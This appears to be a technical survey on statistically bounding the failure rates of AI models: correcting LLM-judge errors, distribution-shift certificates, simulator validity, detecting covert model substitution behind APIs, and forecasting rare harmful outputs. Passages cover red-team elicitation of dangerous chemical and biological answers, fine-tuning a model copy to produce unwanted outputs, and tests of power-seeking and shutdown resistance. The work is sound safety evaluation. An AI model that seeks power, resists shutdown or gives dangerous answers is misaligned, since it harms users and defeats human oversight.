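Suppose a model fails on 1 per cent of inputs, and a judge flags 90 per cent of the failures but also 2 per cent of the correct answers. The judge will flag

$$0.01\times0.90+0.99\times0.02=2.88\text{ per cent}$$

of all answers, and more than two-thirds of the flags will be false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the bias depends on the model's accuracy. A judge with fixed error rates makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse.

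Write $t$ for the judge's detection rate (the share of failures it flags) and $a$ for its false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers it flags). If it flags a share $s$ of all answers, then $s=tr+a(1-r)$, and solving for $r$ gives the standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen:

$$r=\frac{s-a}{t-a}.$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form for failure rates. In the example, $(0.0288-0.02)/0.88$ recovers the true failure rate of 1 per cent. But the tester has to estimate $a$ and $t$ from answers that people have checked. When failures are rare, a small error in the estimate of $a$, the false-alarm rate, can make the corrected failure rate very inaccurate. If the estimate is 2.5 per cent instead of 2, the corrected rate falls to 0.43 per cent, and at 3 per cent it is negative.

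Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a test of whether the failure rate is below a threshold $\alpha$. They convert the threshold into a share of flags, $\alpha'=a+(t-a)\alpha$, and then lower it to allow for sampling error in $s$, $t$ and $a$:

$$s<\alpha'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n}+\alpha^2\frac{t(1-t)}{n_1}+(1-\alpha)^2\frac{a(1-a)}{n_0}}.$$

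Here $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge has marked, and people have checked $n_1$ failures and $n_0$ correct answers. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false claim.

With the same judge, 10,000 judged answers, 100 checked failures and 1,000 checked correct answers, the judge must flag less than 2.11 per cent of the answers to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. It would flag 2.0 per cent on average for a model that never failed, so even a perfect model would be close to the limit. People could support the same claim with far less work by checking 299 random answers themselves and finding no failures. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which their method beats human checking alone, and they illustrate it with a threshold of 25 per cent, where false alarms matter much less.

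For low failure rates, a tester can instead have people review every answer the judge flags. False alarms then add work but do not bias the result, so the tester only has to correct for failures the judge misses. Suppose the judge catches all 30 failures in a trial set, which puts its detection rate above 88 per cent with 97.5 per cent confidence. It then marks 500 fresh answers, and reviewers find no real failures among those it flags. The rate of failures the judge can detect is therefore below 0.74 per cent, also with 97.5 per cent confidence. Dividing by 0.88 puts the full failure rate below about 0.83 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence overall.

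A boundary search can supply the 30 failures. Lee and colleagues show that the standard correction stays valid even if the proportion of failures differs between the checked answers and the test, provided that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. That is a strong assumption here, because a search tends to collect failures that the judge can detect, so the judge's detection rate measured on them may be too high.

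The judge's error rates can also differ between tested models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark biology answers from two models. The difference $t-a$, known as Youden's J, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 it multiplies any error in $s-a$ by about 11. In one of the study's comparisons, using one model's calibration for another led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. A tester who gets a new version of a model should therefore check the judge again on that version's answers.

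Li and colleagues avoid assuming fixed error rates by sending a random share of sessions to people and using their verdicts to correct the judge's. Every real failure must have some chance of being checked by a person. In their coding-agent simulations, the method reduced the number of human labels from 3,045 to 896 but increased the number of sessions needed from 3,045 to 8,943.

A tester can also prove a bound on the judge's own errors. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tune an existing safety judge with a very small adjustment, which in one case takes up only 80 bits. Because such a small adjustment can store little information about the training examples, the judge's error rate on those examples yields a bound on its error rate on new ones. The tester needs access to the judge's parameters but not to those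 of the model under test. The guarantee applies only while the model under test, its settings and the distribution of prompts stay the same.

A bound on the judge's overall error rate gives a bound on the model's failure rate. If the judge is wrong about at most 5 per cent of answers, the true failure rate is within 5 percentage points of the share of answers the judge flags. That margin is useful for showing that a model fails less than 20 per cent of the time. To show that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time, the tester would need a judge with an error rate below 1 per cent, or people to check the judge's verdicts.

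## Does a bound obtained on generated inputs hold for real ones?

Importance weighting works only if the tester can calculate how much more or less often each input occurs in use than in testing. Otherwise, the tester can only assume a limit on how much the two input distributions differ, and calculate the highest failure rate in use that this limit allows.

### Total variation distance

The simplest such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs $A$:

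$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\max_A|p(A)-q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The failure rate in use, $r_p$, can exceed the failure rate on generated inputs, $r_q$, by at most this distance:

$$r_p\le r_q+\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

Suppose 598 generated inputs all pass, which puts $r_q$ below 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the distance is 0.1, the failure rate in use could still be as high as 10.5 per cent. This would happen if a tenth of real inputs were of a kind the generator never produces, replacing inputs the model handles well, and the model failed on all of them. Testing more generated inputs would barely lower this limit, which would still be just over 10 per cent after 100,000 inputs without a failure.

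### A certificate for black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive a bound from a different measure, the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_x\left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2}.$$

It also runs from 0 to 1. If the distance is at most $\rho$, the failure rate in use satisfies

$$r_p\le r_q+2\rho(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{2-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{r_q(1-r_q)}+\rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2r_q),$$

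as long as $\rho^2\le1-\sqrt{r_q}$. The tester needs only the failure rate on generated inputs and a value for $\rho$. The model can be of any kind, whereas most earlier certificates required it to respond smoothly to changes in its input, and testers could not verify that for a large network.

The formula is easier to understand as a sum of two angles. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, and the angle $b$ between the vectors for $p$ and $q$ satisfies $\cos b=1-H^2$. If $a$ is the angle for which $\sin^2a=r_q$, the worst possible failure rate at distance $\rho$ is $\sin^2(a+b)$. When $r_q$ is 0.5 per cent and $\rho$ is 0.1, $a$ is 4.1 degrees and $b$ is 8.1 degrees. Their sum is 12.2 degrees, so the bound is 4.4 per cent.

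| Hellinger distance | No failures on generated inputs | 0.5% failures | 16% failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 12.1% | 41.0% |
| 0.3 | 17.2% | 22.8% | 55.4% |
| 0.5 | 43.8% | 50.8% | 82.1% |

The last column approximates Weber and colleagues' largest experiment. They certified EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier that gets about 16 per cent of ImageNet's photographs wrong, and obtained the first informative bound of this type at that scale. They present the result as a curve, which should lie slightly above the figures in the table because it also allows for sampling error at 99 per cent confidence. At a distance of 0.3, the bound guarantees an accuracy of only a little under 50 per cent.

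To allow for sampling error, Weber and colleagues use inequalities that hold for any bounded loss. These give a looser bound than necessary when failures are rare. With 10,000 inputs, they add about 1.6 percentage points to the estimated failure rate before any allowance for distance. A tester with pass-or-fail results can use the exact binomial limit in the formula instead, because the bound increases with $r_q$.

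Apart from sampling error, the formula gives the tightest possible bound for pass-or-fail results. Suppose users send the same failing inputs that the generator produced, but 4.4 per cent of the time instead of 0.5 per cent. The distribution of real inputs is then exactly 0.1 away from the generator's, and the failure rate equals the bound. A tester can therefore get a better guarantee only by learning more about how real inputs differ from generated ones, for example that they differ only in the mix of categories.

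In one of Weber and colleagues' experiments, the certificate came close to the true error rate. They trained a classifier on digits whose colour gave away the answer, then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. The classifier had learned the colours, so it got the original digits right and the swapped ones wrong. If a tenth of the digits are swapped, the distance is 0.23. For a classifier with no errors on the original digits, the formula then gives a limit of exactly 10 per cent, which is the error rate of a classifier that gets every swapped digit wrong. In another experiment, with 100,000 random changes to the mix of classes, the certificate always held but was well above the observed error rates, because random changes seldom produce the worst case.

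### Who supplies the distance?

The tester has to supply $\rho$, and the certificate is only as reliable as that value. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the distance from data is largely an open problem.

If only the mix of known categories changes, the distance is easy to calculate. It is 0.14 between the customer who sends 60% invoices and 40% letters and the one who sends 40% invoices and 60% letters. But a tester who knows the proportions can reweight the results and doesn't need a worst-case bound.

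In other cases, a tester can show that the distance is large but not that it is small. For example, the tester can train a classifier to tell generated inputs from real ones. If it is right 70 per cent of the time on new inputs, half of them generated and half real, the total variation distance is at least 0.4 and the Hellinger distance at least 0.29. The certificate could then give no upper limit below about 21 per cent for the failure rate on real inputs, even if the model fails on only 0.5 per cent of generated ones. Even if the classifier does no better than chance, a better one might still find a difference.

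Both distances also count differences that don't affect the model. A simulator's pictures may all contain slight rendering patterns that no camera produces. The simulated and real pictures then don't overlap at all, so both distances are 1 and the bounds allow any failure rate. Similarly, questions written by a language model could be easy to recognise by their phrasing but exactly as hard as users' questions.

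Testers usually avoid this problem by describing each input with a few features, such as the distance to a runway, and comparing how often those features occur in generated and real inputs. They then have to assume, as with weighting by category, that generated inputs resemble real ones. To test that assumption, they must check the generated inputs or repeat the tests in more realistic conditions.

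### Do the generated failures count as failures?

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared five generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Besides DLFuzz, Sinvad and DeepJanus, they tested DeepXplore, which alters pixels as DLFuzz does, and Feature Perturbations, which changes an image generator's settings as Sinvad does. For each digit task, every generator produced 100 misclassified images, always starting from a 5. For ImageNet, every generator except DeepJanus produced 20, always starting from a pizza.

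Each image was judged by two people, drawn from 220 recruited online. An image was valid if both saw some class from the task in it, and Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two disagreed. The first figure in the table is the share of images that were valid, and the second is the share of valid images that still showed the original class.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
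|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not applicable |

A misclassified image is a real failure only if it is readable and still belongs to its intended class. Nearly all of Sinvad's house numbers were readable, but most had turned into a different digit, so only about 8 per cent were real failures. Mimicry's blended images often changed digit too.

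False failures make the measured failure rate too high, which wastes effort but does not invalidate an upper bound. Missed failures would invalidate it, because they make the measured rate too low. For example, if a 5 has turned into a 6 and the classifier still outputs "5", the tester wrongly records a pass. Riccio and Tonella examined only apparent failures, so they did not estimate how often this happens.

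They also tested two programs that check validity automatically. Both use a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary images, and reject images that it reconstructs badly. The programs' verdicts matched people's 78 per cent of the time on average, but some of the mistakes were systematic. The programs rejected almost all of DeepJanus's house numbers, apparently because these were black and white, although people found 61 per cent of them valid. They also accepted all of Sinvad's photographs, including those in which people could see no real object.

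Even if a generated image is valid, users may never send one like it. Riccio and Tonella note that the pixel changes made by DeepXplore and DLFuzz resemble deliberate attacks and would rarely occur in ordinary use. These tools are therefore better suited to testing security than to estimating how often a classifier will fail.

### Repeating driving tests in another simulator

In driving tests, a tester can run the same road or traffic situation in a second simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, did this with three lane-keeping networks and three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. They searched for roads on which a car left its lane, then ran some of the failing roads five times in each simulator the search had not used. They counted a failure as confirmed only if it occurred in every run.

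On average, 47 per cent of the failures found in one simulator also occurred in both of the others. When the search used two simulators together and looked for roads that failed in both, 70 per cent of those failures also occurred in the third. This comparison favours the paired search, because its failures had to recur in only one more simulator. If each extra simulator independently reproduced about 69 per cent of failures, about 47 per cent would recur in two, so the stricter check could explain the whole difference.

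Whether a bound on the failure rate still holds depends mainly on how many passes turn into failures. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. For one of the two driving systems, Autoware Mini, the simple simulator supplied the exact positions of obstacles, while the detailed one made the car detect them with simulated laser sensors. The simulators gave the same verdict on 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for the other system, FrenetiX. Most of the agreement was on passes. When the simulators disagreed, the scenario had usually passed in the simple one and failed in the detailed one.

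The *SimFusion* method trains a classifier to predict where the two simulators will agree, and uses the simple one only there. To check this, Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20 per cent failed in an emergency-braking test and 16 per cent in the FrenetiX test. These scenarios came from searches for dangerous situations, so the failure rates would probably be lower in ordinary driving. The observed rates are still far too high to justify transferring a 1 per cent bound from the simple simulator to the detailed one.

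In a third test, another car cut into the lane ahead. Six searches in the simple simulator ran 3,675 scenarios and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Six searches in the detailed simulator found 772 failures in 1,920 scenarios. A tester with only the simple simulator could have run thousands more scenarios and still missed the problem.

### From the simulator to a test track

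Even a detailed simulator can differ from a real road. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compared the two using a self-driving Lincoln that turned right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. The researchers built a virtual copy of a test track and simulated 1,294 versions of the scene, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they waited. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, and 2 per cent of the simulations were unsafe.

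They then chose seven versions to repeat on the track with a dummy pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs in the first row ended in a collision with the dummy. The simulator was clearly useful for finding danger, since random simulated scenes were unsafe only 2 per cent of the time. There is much weaker evidence that scenes that pass in simulation are also safe in reality. Even if the 15 runs of safe versions had been independent, one unsafe run among them would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 28 per cent.

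The distances also differed a great deal. In the run that was unsafe on the track but safe in simulation, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track and 5.85 metres in the simulator. In five track runs of another version, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The researchers therefore simulated several runs again with the timings recorded on the track, but the car's path still differed substantially. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

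### Checking a simulator's failure rate

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose comparing failure rates directly, which avoids the need to measure the distance between distributions. The tester chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an error probability $\alpha$, and accepts the simulator if

$$\Pr\left(|\hat r_{\text{sim}}-\hat r_{\text{real}}|<\varepsilon\right)>1-\alpha,$$

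where $\hat r_{\text{sim}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{real}}$ are the estimated failure rates in simulation and on the road.

In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The chance that the estimates agree to within 2 percentage points is 83 per cent, below the required 95. Doubling the number of simulations raises this chance only to 91 per cent, so the tester has to improve the simulator before it passes. The tester then runs 50,000 simulations, which put the simulated rate between 2.69 and 2.98 per cent.

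That narrow interval applies only to the simulator. A cautious tester has to add the 2-point tolerance, which raises the upper limit for real driving to about 5 per cent. The 500 real scenarios alone give almost the same limit, so the 50,000 simulations hardly improve the bound, though they may still help engineers find faults.

The check is also unreliable when failures are rare. If the car fails in one real scenario in 10,000, 500 real scenarios have a 95 per cent chance of including no failures. A simulator that leaves out the cause of the failures will probably show none either, so the two will appear to agree perfectly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that confidence in the simulator must then come partly from other evidence, such as the quality of its physical models. They also note that two failure rates can match even when the failures are quite different.

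The same comparison would work for a language model, with real users' prompts in place of road scenarios. But collecting prompts is much easier than running road tests, and a tester who can collect and judge a random sample of 300 real prompts can bound the failure rate without using generated prompts.

### When the model behind the API changes

A bound applies only to the model version that the tester queried. It may no longer hold if the provider updates the model without changing its name, or if a company that resells access passes requests to a cheaper model.

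*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) detects such changes with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Different models give the same answers about common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure facts change from one attempt to the next. On questions between these extremes, a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models often answer differently. In tests on four models, each repeated 84 to 93 per cent of its earlier answers to such questions, while the others matched only 44 to 79 per cent.

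The auditor asks the official model to suggest obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The auditor keeps the questions that the model answers consistently under different settings, then asks them again to measure how often its answers change. The upper 99 per cent confidence limit on that rate becomes the allowance for ordinary variation. The auditor then asks the suspect API the same questions and uses a binomial test to check whether the number of disagreements is too high for that allowance.

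For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the official model gave inconsistent answers to 3 of 224 questions, which gives an allowance of 4.4 per cent, or about 10 questions. On one reseller's API, the mismatch rate was 13.4 per cent, or about 30 questions, and the test flagged it.

Fang and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 models. The test detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier, and raised no false alarms when they retested the same 16 models. It also flagged 7 of 28 APIs on six resale platforms. A flag means that the API's answers differ from the official model's, but it does not identify the cause. An audit cost at most $0.67, even for GPT-6 Astra.

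The official models also changed over time, though all 16 still gave consistent answers after seven weeks. At nine weeks, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's self-disagreement rate had risen from 1.7 to 7.8 per cent. Fang and colleagues retested 11 models after about six months and found that GLM-5's rate had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 per cent.

An alarm is a good reason to stop relying on an old bound, but the absence of one doesn't show that the bound still holds. With the Sonnet questions, the test would not raise an alarm until about 16 of the 224 answers (7 per cent) disagreed. It would probably miss a change that spoiled another 2 per cent of answers, even though that would break a 1 per cent bound. The questions also test only factual recall, so a model could become worse at arithmetic without affecting the result.

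Some real changes went undetected. Fang and colleagues tested nine versions of two models hosted by other providers, most of them compressed to run more cheaply, and the standard test flagged none. A more sensitive test, which compared answers question by question, distinguished four of the nine from the originals. The standard test also missed 13 of 85 substitutions in which the replacement was more expensive than the advertised model. If a reseller sends only some requests to another model, that share must be at least 15 to 55 per cent, depending on the models, for two rounds of questions to detect it 95 per cent of the time.

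A tester who needs a current bound must therefore run a confirmation sample on the current version. The tester can reuse the old inputs if nobody used them to develop or choose the new version. Otherwise the tester needs new ones, since a provider that logged the earlier queries could have trained on them.

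## Can failures too rare to appear in testing be forecast?

If a model passes all of 1,000 random queries, the binomial upper limit on its failure rate is still about 0.3 per cent, and only more queries can lower it. But the model may have come much closer to failing on some queries than on others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close the model came to failing on each query and uses the closest cases to forecast the worst result among many more queries.

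### A probability for each query

Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's output shows a particular unwanted behaviour. This equals one minus the pass probability if the judge rejects exactly the outputs that show that behaviour. Two harmful requests might have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a hundred and one in a million, even if the model has refused both every time so far.

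The tester can estimate this probability by running the query many times and counting the bad outputs, but an elicitation probability of one in a million produces only one bad output per million runs on average. Alternatively, the tester can choose one harmful reply in advance and multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to each token in that reply. This takes a single pass through the model and works for very small probabilities. However, it counts only one wording of the harmful reply, and it requires an API that returns probabilities for text the model did not write.

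### Why the largest scores should fall on a line

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

using natural logarithms. The score is −2.63 when $p$ is one in a million and 0.37 when $p$ is one half, and it rises without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Any score therefore converts back into a valid probability, however far the tester extrapolates.

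Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that, among the highest scores, each equal step upwards cuts this share by the same factor:

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b,$$

where $a$ is negative. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that the maximum exceeds $x$ is

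$$1-e^{-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}}\approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

when $x$ is large. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line with slope $-1/\beta$.

The theory does not establish that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue for this by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the prediction error changes steadily with the logarithm of the computation used. They suggest that trying more queries is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the case for using it depends on experiments.

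Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. By definition $S(Q(n))=1/n$, so

$$-\log n=aQ(n)+b,\qquad Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

Jones and colleagues print the last step with $\log n-b$, which is a sign error. The forecast probability is $e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$. They find $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set.

In an invented example, the top 1 per cent of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$, and the top 0.1 per cent reach $10^{-4}$. The line through these two points has $a=-5.68$ and $b=-19.5$.

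| One query in | $-\log p$ | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.41 to the score, which multiplies $-\log p$ by two-thirds. With the sign as printed, the formula would give a probability of about 99 per cent for the first row, but the tester measured one in a million.

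The 1.7 per cent is the forecast for the worst single query among 100,000. If the model answers each of the 100,000 once, the chance of at least one bad output is about 10 per cent, because the next-worst queries each have a small chance of producing one too. Jones and colleagues call this combined chance the aggregate risk.

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the top 0.1 per cent had reached $3\times10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would be about 0.3 per cent, and at $3\times10^{-4}$ it would be about 6 per cent.

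### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main test, Jones and colleagues used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics, and the researchers split these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models, measuring each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model would give one fixed harmful reply for that topic. They then compared the forecast with the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set.

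For comparison, they also used a "log-normal method", which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set. Its forecasts depend mostly on ordinary queries rather than the most dangerous ones.

| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet 72 per cent of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these errors were differences between very small numbers, since the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the typical error from a factor of about 100 to about 20.

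In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues avoided using the fixed reply by sampling 100 or 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained a key term. The average forecasting error was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst one in the evaluation set. This is encouraging because a tester could repeat it through any API. But 500 samples cannot measure a probability much below 0.2 per cent, so the test covered a much narrower range of probabilities than the first, and large errors were less likely.

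They also tested the method on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, varying the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. On single questions, their forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When they combined the results of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

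None of these forecasts reached more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, since that requires extending the line only somewhat further, but this depends on the line staying straight.

### Three sources of error

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse what happens when it doesn't and how much error remains when it does.

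Fitting a line to ten random points introduces some error. Suppose a tester has 44 evaluation queries and wants to forecast the worst of 891, about 20 times as many. Even if the true relationship is a straight line, the root-mean-square error is as large as the change in score from making the deployment 25 times larger or smaller. The forecasts also tend to be too high, because the fit treats the highest of 44 scores as one that 1 query in 45 would exceed. On a logarithmic scale that score is usually rarer, so the fitted line is too steep. This may be why only 34 per cent of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

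The second source of error is curvature. If the highest scores rise more slowly than the line, the forecast is too high, and if they rise faster, it is too low. Extreme value theory does not rule out curvature. For example, the normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel type, but the logarithm of its upper tail is curved.

Forecasts are most dangerously wrong when the evaluation set lacks a kind of query that causes failures. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always makes the model fail. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 90 per cent chance of containing none that use it, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The ten highest evaluation scores then describe only the other queries, and no method of fitting them will reveal the trick. Even a tiny difference between test and real inputs can have the same effect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions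 can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst scores, if the deployment is large enough.

They then tested the method on real users' chatbot prompts that the dataset's moderation labels marked as toxic. The unwanted behaviour was a reply beginning with an offensive word. They tried eleven open-weight models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and forecast from 44 prompts. The forecasts were too low for all eleven, which is the dangerous direction because it understates the risk. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts did worst, the highest actual probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size. These figures are for the worst case, and 44 prompts is less than half of Jones and colleagues' smallest evaluation set. Still, this is the closest thing to an independent replication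 on natural prompts.

A larger evaluation set does not reliably fix this. In another experiment with a similar score, Schwarzer and Niekum always forecast ten times beyond the evaluation set. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. For other scores, such as reply length, the average forecast was too high at all three sizes. A tester cannot assume that the method's errors will be on the safe side or in a consistent direction.

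Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. On the toxic prompts, one version of this fine-tuning barely changed one small model but cut the forecast's squared error to about a third. Developers could do this before release, but a tester with only API access could not.

Checking the shape of the tail would also take far more than ten points. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) compared the toxicity of a model's replies with and without noise added to its inputs. With 100 tail points per condition, the noise seemed to make the tail much heavier, and the fit passed a goodness-of-fit test. With 15 times as many prompts, the difference shrank by a factor of 30 and was negligible. Zhou calculates that detecting even a moderate difference in tail shape requires about 1,570 tail points per condition.

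The same study provides some support for the Gumbel assumption. After Zhou converted the toxicity scores to log-odds, the tails of four models were close to the Gumbel type, although two appeared slightly lighter. But these scores were for single replies and on a different scale from Jones and colleagues' elicitation scores, so the support is indirect.

### Making rare replies more common

A tester can use importance weighting instead of extrapolating, but this needs a proposal distribution that produces failures. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) build one by altering the weights of a copy of the model until it often produces the unwanted output. They then sample replies from the copy and weight them to estimate the original model's failure probability.

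They tested this on more than 300 events in two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The events were unusual outputs to fixed prompts, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the work needed to alter the copy.

The main danger is that the copy learns only some of the ways the original model fails. If the copy rarely produces a failure that is relatively common in the original, that failure has a very large weight but seldom appears in the sample. Most estimates will then be too low, even though the observed weights may look stable. Yang and colleagues add a penalty that discourages the copy from concentrating on a few failures, but acknowledge that the penalty cannot recover kinds of failure that the search misses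 altogether.

Importance sampling can also complement extrapolation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate the probability that a query produces any harmful output. This estimate could replace the single fixed reply that Jones and colleagues use. Yang and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling when the probability is around one in 10,000. The tester would still have to extrapolate from the tested queries to the rest, and both methods need access to the model's internals.

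*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no proposal distribution. The tester starts many replies to one prompt, pauses them at intervals, and groups those that seem about equally likely to end in failure. The tester then copies replies in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the replies' weights so that each group's total stays the same. The summed weight of the failed replies estimates the failure probability. This estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, but poor groups make it very noisy.

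Liu and colleagues tested the method on an event with a probability of about one in 80,000. The best versions, which grouped replies by the model's internal representations, needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling. A version that used only the judge's score of the unfinished text was less efficient than plain sampling. A tester could run this version without access to the model's internals, if the API can continue a partial reply.

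### Searching for rare prompts

The methods above estimate how often a given prompt leads to failure, but finding the rare prompts that cause failures is a separate problem. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that when failures are very rare, importance sampling over prompts often finds no failing prompt and so gives an estimate of zero. They search among the model's internal activations instead, so their method again can't be used on a black-box model. It often did best when underestimates and overestimates were penalised about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily.

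*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. It uses multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester draws random prompts, scores how severe each response is, and keeps the worst fraction, which sets a severity threshold. The tester then makes small random changes to those prompts to produce a new set, rejecting any change that brings the response below the threshold. The tester then raises the threshold and repeats the process.

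If the tester keeps the worst tenth three times, and 40 per cent of the final set reach the target severity, the estimated probability is

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.4=0.0004,$$

or one prompt in 2,500. With 100 prompts in each set, this takes at most 400 queries, whereas 400 plain random prompts would most likely include no failure. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries per estimate. They looked for extremely long responses and, in the open-weight models, for repetitive ones.

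Splitting needs a score that rises as the model approaches failure. Length and repetition suit it because a program can measure both on a scale. A score that records only whether an agent has deleted a database can't guide the search until the first deletion.

The prompts are also unlike ordinary requests. So that they can make small changes to a prompt, Eshra and colleagues turn a short list of random numbers into a sequence of tokens, using the vocabulary of a second language model whose internals they can read. The tokens need not form a sentence, and a different second model gives a different distribution of prompts and different failure probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in use.

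## Does a fitted boundary predict success and failure on new inputs?

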